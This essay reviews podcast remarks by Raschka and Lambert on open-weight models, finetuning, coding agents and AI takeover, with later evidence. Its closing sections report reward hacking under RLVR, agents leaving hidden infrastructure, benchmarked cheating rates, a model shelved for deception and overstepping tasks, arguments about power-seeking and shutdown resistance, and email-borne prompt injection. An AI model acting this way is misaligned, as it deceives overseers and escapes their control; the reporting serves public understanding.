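The training cost also depends on the rental price of GPUs. Lambert told Fridman that 1,000 GPUs can cost $100,000 a day, which is about $4.20 per GPU-hour and would double DeepSeek's bill to more than $10 million. His institute estimated that OLMo 3, a much smaller model, cost about $2 million, counting the whole GPU rental period, including engineering problems and repeated runs. He estimated that building open models that stay half a generation to a generation behind the closed ones costs roughly $100 million. A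 company that budgets $5 million based on DeepSeek's figure would probably run out of money long before it had a comparable model.

DeepSeek's reasoning training was far cheaper. Raschka recalled that it cost $100,000 to $200,000, which is why he considers the middle level realistic. Companies can now also pay for finetuning as a service, for instance from Thinking Machines, and let the provider deal with GPU failures.

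A finetuned model can quickly go out of date. Raschka imagined a company that spends heavily on a model based on Qwen 3, only for Qwen 4 to do the job better without any finetuning. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 (145.6 points in Epoch AI's data), Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 (148.2) and Kimi K2.6 in April (151.6). A company that needed six months to finetune K2 Thinking would have finished after K2.6 came out. It could still keep its training examples and tests and, as Raschka noted, repeat the procedure on a newer model.

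He also warned about private data. Lawyers can't simply paste client files into ChatGPT, he said, and text that people upload may end up in the training data. He seemed to apply this to every API, but OpenAI has by default kept data from its API and business products out of training since 2023. The data still goes to another company's computers, which a contract or privacy law may forbid. A business can avoid this by running a model on its own machines.

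Even then, finetuning is seldom the first step. If the documents fit into the model's context (the text it can take in at once), Raschka would just put them there. He said that many local models could take more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a Harry Potter book by his rough estimate. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) handles larger collections. The software cuts the documents into pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It also turns the question into numbers, finds the pieces whose numbers are most similar and gives them to the model. A law firm could use RAG to find a case from 1983, but the model receives only fragments and may miss something that depends on the whole file. Raschka's rule is to measure how well the simple method works before spending three months on a system that may be one per cent better.

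He told Fridman that he expects pharmaceutical, legal and financial companies to go much further, eventually hiring people from the leading laboratories and training models on data nobody else can get, such as clinical trials.

### How far behind the open models are

The case for using an open model depends partly on how far ahead the closed ones are. Raschka told Fridman that in 2026 no company would have a technology that the others lacked, because researchers change jobs and take their ideas with them. He expected budgets and hardware to make the difference. On Digital Disruption he hypothesized that the models were now about equally good and that the difference came from the software around them, which manages tools, context and earlier conversation. He guessed that DeepSeek's model would do almost as well if it ran behind the software of ChatGPT or Gemini.

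Cryptography announcements in December prompted Raschka to measure the gap the same day. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he used a single index of test scores for models released since May 2024. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

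The gap has not steadily closed. On the day of release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Ergo 175. Open models' lag is smallest on release days, since it then grows by a day every day until the next release.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several, Mozilla based one on data about the length of tasks models can complete, and the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks.

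| What was measured | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
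| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The last two rows matter most to a buyer. Benchmark contamination may explain part of the difference, although the private tests may also measure harder skills. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag on its own index at three months, so by that measure the lag had grown slightly by May 2026.

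A lag of only months fits Raschka's view that ideas spread. But he notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag doesn't rule out secret methods.

His claim about budgets and hardware needs qualifying. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about eleven times as much computation as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi came out less than six months later and scored 148.2 on the index against GPT-5's 150.0, a difference within the margin of error. xAI's Grok 4 used perhaps 86 times as much computation as Kimi and scored 147.4. The estimates for the closed models are speculative, but they suggest that a larger budget helps a lab reach a given score early more reliably than it keeps the lab ahead. Amazon has more hardware than Moonshot, but its open model is three months further behind than Moonshot's.

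Raschka's prediction left out another advantage of closed companies. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggested that these companies could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. Developers who release weights for others to run see little of that feedback.

The hypothesis about software is the least tested. Lambert gave it some support on the Lex Fridman Podcast when he said that anyone can select the same model in three coding tools and that Claude Code does far better than the other two. This shows that software matters, but not that models no longer differ. Testing Raschka's claim would require keeping the software fixed and changing the model. Published rankings don't do this cleanly, and Mozilla notes that its figures for two leading closed models are for complete systems with fallbacks. When Raschka compared models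 in December, the leaders were 31 points apart.

For many companies the gap may not matter. Mozilla found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on another index and cost 60 per cent as much. Lambert argues in Interconnects that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models make a task cheaper once they can do it. He expects companies to use open models more and more for repetitive work.

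### The dispute over releasing weights

Fridman raised the possibility that governments would take over AI development as a secret military project. Raschka did not think this "even remotely possible" between 2025 and 2027. He compared AI to computers and chips. Huawei had learned to make AI chips within a few years, and he argued that nobody could contain such knowledge in the age of the internet. Lambert agreed. He said that training a model costs between $1 million and $100 million, which many people around the world can raise, and that the United States could not keep foreign models out without its own version of China's Great Firewall.

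Critics of open release worry more about the finished weights than about the knowledge. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, block a customer or repair a fault for everyone at once. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this, and it can't recall the copies. The freedom to finetune, which Raschka values, also lets people train away a model's refusals. A small criminal group can't find $100 million to train a model, as a government or a large company can, but it can download one that someone else paid for.

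By October 2026, the critics had an example. When developers of the Firefox browser fix a security hole, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the correction to find the hole. Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and required only one click from the victim.

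Lambert does not think every model should be open. He told Fridman that he would not want to train and release an image generator, because someone could use it on a laptop to harm other people. But he saw no "civilizational risk" in open-source models.

Delaying a technology can be useful even though nobody can contain it forever. If open models reach a given level of hacking skill six or seven months after closed ones, defenders have that long to use the closed models to find and repair security holes. The weakness of the critics' position is that one company gains little time by holding back a model if a competitor releases a similar one a month later. A delay would require developers in at least two countries to cooperate.

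Some Americans worry instead about depending on China. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lambert said that many American start-ups make money by hosting Chinese open-weight models. He also said that the company behind the coding tool Cursor had finetuned one to make its own model, Composer, which sometimes answers in Chinese. He said larger American companies want to build on open models but are wary of Chinese ones. Running a model locally avoids sending data to China, but the model may still have hidden faults, and its developer may stop releasing new versions.

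Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Lambert would rather give companies an American alternative, and since 2025 he has campaigned for the United States to invest more in its own open models.

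## Programming, hype and human control of AI

### Solving coding, and the work that remains

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Raschka said he had no doubt that LLMs would at some point solve coding the way calculators solved calculating. Nobody needs a person to work out a number any more, and he expected people would one day say "Build that website" and get a really good one. But when Geoff Nielson asked him on Digital Disruption whether developers would become obsolete, he said no. The first version of a program is usually not the final one, he said, and someone has to use it, test it and change it; "everything is still work". He even doubted that anyone would ever be able to get a program just by naming it.

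The two forecasts are compatible if coding means turning a clear request into a program that runs. Building software also includes working out what to request, and a calculator doesn't help with that, since it multiplies whatever numbers you enter. There is still some tension over the amount of work, because Raschka told Fridman that the user would "maybe refine" the website but told Nielson that refining would stay a lot of work. The calculator comparison is also only partly reassuring. Engineers kept their jobs, but the people who did sums for them all day, whose job title was "computer", did not.

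Raschka uses LLMs differently depending on the task. He used to run a script to crop and convert figures for his blog. An LLM wrote him a Mac app that does this when he drags a file in. That took one or two hours, although he had never built a Mac app and has no idea how the code works. He also added a dark-mode button to his website in a day, after putting it off for years because he expected it to take weeks or months. He still writes most of his research code by hand, because writing it makes him think through the experiment. He then has an LLM check the code or copy a correction from one script into the others.

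In January 2026, Raschka was not yet comfortable with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that can work through a whole project by itself. "Maybe I'm a control freak," he said. Other experienced programmers felt the same. Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed experienced developers working with AI agents for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). The title refers to "vibe coding", in which people accept the model's code without reading it.

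Nielson had heard that one developer might soon do the work of ten, and Raschka saw "a kernel of truth" in that. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a project and an LLM makes that part ten times faster, the project takes 60 + 4 = 64 per cent of the old time, so the developer gets about 1.6 times as much done. Even if the LLM wrote the code instantly, the developer would get only about 1.7 times as much done. To do the work of ten, a developer would have to hand over 90 per cent of the work, including most of the testing and revising.

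Even if there is still work for programmers, there may not be enough for as many of them. If a program takes a fifth of the hours it used to, customers have to want five times as much software to keep the same number of programmers busy. They may, because people find new uses for software when it is cheaper, but Raschka's Mac app didn't create a job for a programmer. His argument is a reason to think the occupation will survive, but he didn't estimate demand, so it doesn't show how many people will work in it.

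### Half a million lines in eleven days

By July, Claude had done a far larger coding job than any Raschka had described. Jarred Sumner reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that it had moved Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. Reading that much in 11 days would mean reading about 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day, so the engineer can't have checked the code the way Raschka checks his, and must have relied mainly on tests. Sumner had an interest in the result, since Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, but Bun is open source, so anyone can inspect it.

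A translation like this has an unusually exact specification, because the old program shows what the new one should do and engineers can run the same tests on both. Bun is therefore strong evidence for the calculator comparison, but it provides little evidence about software that nobody has designed yet.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. On research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, a habit that Raschka says builders must avoid. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so people can't yet leave the testing and revising to them. However, Epoch AI is one small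 organisation with a high standard, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Programmers had already met the same limit. Willison's *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (2026) includes the heading "The bottleneck has moved to testing". Raschka noticed it as the maintainer of mlxtend, a library he began as a student, when two or three people suddenly sent him more proposed changes than he had time to read, probably with an LLM's help. Skipping this work can cause serious problems. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport passes on a message from a senior engineer whose enthusiasm faded after features he had generated with Claude Code crashed his company's product, though we can't tell from one account how often that happens.

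### Losing the skill, or the fun

Raschka also worries about what AI does to programmers. He told Fridman that if an LLM wrote all his code, he would spend eight hours a day managing it, and after two years he might no longer feel proud of his work. Finding a difficult bug yourself is "the best feeling in the world", he said. But he is happy to let AI do dull work. His wife's book-club podcast had up to a hundred broken links in the notes for an episode, and ChatGPT saved her about two hours of repairs.

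Fridman cited a survey of 791 professional developers, of whom about 80 per cent found their work more enjoyable with AI. Raschka replied that the average mixes the work people love with chores they would gladly give up. Some programmers do enjoy handing over the main part of the work. Ronacher (2025), a well-known Python developer, wrote that he had come to prefer leading a "virtual programmer intern" to typing the code himself. Obie Fernandez, quoted in Willison (2025), thinks agents will seem irrelevant to people who enjoy the physical act of writing code but will leave more room for people who care about the decisions. Raschka doesn't fit either description, because he makes the decisions by writing the code.

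In the same survey, senior developers were more likely than junior ones to ship code that was mostly AI-generated. Raschka would have guessed the opposite. He thought the models might not yet be good enough for the juniors' tasks, or that experts might get more out of them because they know how to review the code. If the second explanation is right, it raises a question he put to Fridman about how anyone becomes an expert without first struggling with the work. He compared this to learning from a mathematics textbook, where reading the solution teaches you more if you have tried the problem first.

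Raschka suggests studying for perhaps two hours a day without an LLM and using one the rest of the time. That's easier for someone who works for himself than for a junior employee whose colleagues deliver twice as fast. Employers have a reason to protect those hours, because a company that stops training beginners will eventually run short of people who can check what the models write.

### Amplification and general intelligence

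Lambert told Fridman that the dream of one general AI system useful to everybody was "kind of dying", though Fridman doubted this. Such a system is often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. Lambert thought it was reasonable to define AGI as an AI that could replace most remote workers. Raschka did not expect the companies to slow down, and his essay *The State Of LLMs 2025* (2025) had found no sign of progress levelling off. He thought they would release better models and improve everything around those models. He expected "amplification, but not a paradigm change", with LLMs making their own developers more productive, as well as researchers in other fields, such as robotics.

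One of his examples was the recursive language model, from a paper published on 31 December 2025. If a 12-chapter book is too long to process at once, the model can split it up, call itself to summarize each chapter and combine the summaries. This lets it handle the whole book without any change to its weights.

Agents extend this idea by running an LLM in a loop. The LLM chooses an action, such as running a test, the surrounding software, called the harness, carries it out and returns the result, and the LLM chooses the next action. In his April 2026 article *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka explained the parts of a coding agent using a small one of his own. He repeated his guess that the best models now differ mainly in the software around them, but added that training a model for its particular harness usually helps. That month he told Vanishing Gradients, in *LLM Architecture in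 2026* (2026), that he was interested both in using new models in agents and in looking at how they work. By August, the slides for his talk *From Conventional LLMs to Reasoning Models to Agents* (2026) presented the LLM in a harness as the stage after reasoning models.

Whether his forecast held up depends on what counts as a paradigm. When he described RLVR to Nielson as a new paradigm, it was only a year old. If a paradigm means a method, he seems to have been right about 2026, because the agents still run on LLMs and, as far as outsiders can tell, companies still train those models in much the same stages.

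The results are harder to describe as more of the same. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects a network. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that the three wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, which they then verified and simplified. Describing AI as an amplifier of people's own ideas doesn't fit this case, because the main ideas weren't theirs.

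In a similar example from physics, Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations (*TheoPhysEval*, October 2026). A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. The problems were well defined, and people could check the answers.

"Amplification" describes everyday science better. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But testing has become the slow part, as it has in software. About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

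Raschka's doubts about AGI concerned specialisation. He expected banks, law firms and drug companies to develop in-house models, and asked whether these would differ much from the specialised algorithms of the past. He also told Nielson that finetuning a model on code will probably make it worse at mathematics or Spanish. He thought the real breakthrough was having a general model to start from.

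He also gave Nielson an example of how hype hides the difference. In 2025, the hierarchical reasoning model, a very small network, did well on the ARC logic puzzles, and people compared it with ChatGPT. Developers can train it to solve those puzzles or Sudoku, but it can't translate a sentence.

That objection is weaker against the results of late 2026, because OpenAI's Astra models are general-purpose. Epoch AI's tests are now a better reason not to call them AGI, because an AI that can't meet one employer's standard on any of the tasks it tried can't yet replace most remote workers.

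### Agents with access to your accounts

Raschka said another obstacle to open-ended tasks is that users have to specify what they want. An LLM can respond to a request for text with a clarifying question or work in smaller steps. He found it much less clear how to guide a model through booking a trip, even before considering the risk that it enters credit card details wrongly. Lambert answered that tools such as Claude Code already respond to vague plans with questions. An agent could also learn users' preferences from their calendars and old messages, but they would have to let it read them.

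In January 2026, Raschka said he did not know whether he would "today give an LLM access to my emails", even just to sort them, and called it a huge risk. He said that tools reduce hallucinations, or invented facts, but don't end them. The model has to look something up when it needs to, and it may then pick the wrong website.

Fridman hoped for agents that make mistakes no more than 1 per cent of the time. At that rate, an agent that handles 50 emails a day would make about 180 mistakes a year. Putting a message in the wrong folder does little harm, but nobody can take back a confidential email sent to the wrong person. An LLM also receives the user's instructions and the email as one stream of text, so an attacker can send an email containing instructions that the model may follow.

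Many people were less hesitant. Twelve days after Fridman published the interview, *The Rise of The Claw with OpenClaw's Peter Steinberger* (Hanselman, 2026) covered a new wave of AI tools that access the user's own computer. Raschka talked about agents on TWIML AI two weeks later, and according to the episode summary, reliability was still people's main concern when designing them.

On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can send email and make purchases through any account the user connects, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October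 2026). Some of these users may never have given Muse access to their email. Muse's popularity also doesn't make Raschka's caution wrong, since people often accept a risk for convenience.

### Why Raschka does not fear a takeover

Near the end of the four and a half hours, Fridman asked whether humanity would be all right. Lambert, who called himself a worrier, thought so because people tend to find a way to solve their problems. Raschka's reason had to do with AI itself. He gave it in about a minute, and it has four steps:

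1. Humans are conscious, and they decide what they want to do.
2. AI in its current form does not decide, so a person has to tell it what to do.
3. The person who gives the instructions is in charge, however powerful the tool.
4. Things can therefore go wrong only if someone explicitly programs an AI to do harm.

For safety, whether an AI system is conscious matters less than whether it steers towards some result and whether people wanted that result. A chess program works towards checkmate and counters its opponent's attempts to prevent it, though hardly anyone thinks the program is conscious.

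An LLM may behave in ways its developers did not want, because nobody programs its behaviour line by line. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score. If a model can pass the tests in a programming exercise by recognising them instead of solving the problem, RLVR rewards the trick as much as a real solution. The freedom that Raschka admires in RLVR lets a model discover ways to cheat as well as useful reasoning steps.

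Instructions also leave much unspecified. D Niu, the guest on the Software Defined Interviews episode *Genius Fruit Flies, a Fake Company, and Agents That Delete the Logs*, left the software company Datadog to study how agents misbehave at work. She built a fake company to watch them and found that they left behind computing infrastructure nobody knew about.

The security company Gray Swan measured such behaviour across 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. In September, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves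 new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

OpenAI very probably didn't set out to build a deceptive model, so Raschka's last step is wrong as he put it. But these cases are far from a takeover. A model that cheats is usually taking a shortcut to a goal that someone gave it. People who fear a takeover also argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computers, and that a system can't reach its goal once it is switched off. A capable agent might therefore seek power or resist a shutdown without being told to. Neither Gray Swan's cheating rates nor OpenAI's decision tests that argument.

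Raschka's view is most convincing as a description of the systems he knew in January 2026. An LLM computes only when a program runs it, and it retains nothing between sessions unless the software stores it. People write that software, choose the tools and can take them away. If a tool sometimes does the wrong thing, engineers can test it, limit its access or decide not to release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Its successor had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

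This defence gets weaker as people let agents do more on their own. Earlier in the interview, Raschka wondered whether there would still be a person to say "Build that website" or whether AI would just build websites, and he left the question open. Dots can already act without a new request, so "telling it what to do" may come to mean giving one instruction, followed by weeks of activity that nobody watches.

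Raschka limited his claim to "AI in its current implementation", but immediately added, "I can't see it changing". If he meant that AI will always need instructions, he gave no reason. His working habits are a better argument for human control than his point about consciousness. He reads the code he cares about and was unwilling to give a model his email. If an AI can't get around limits like these, they help even if it pursues aims that nobody gave it.
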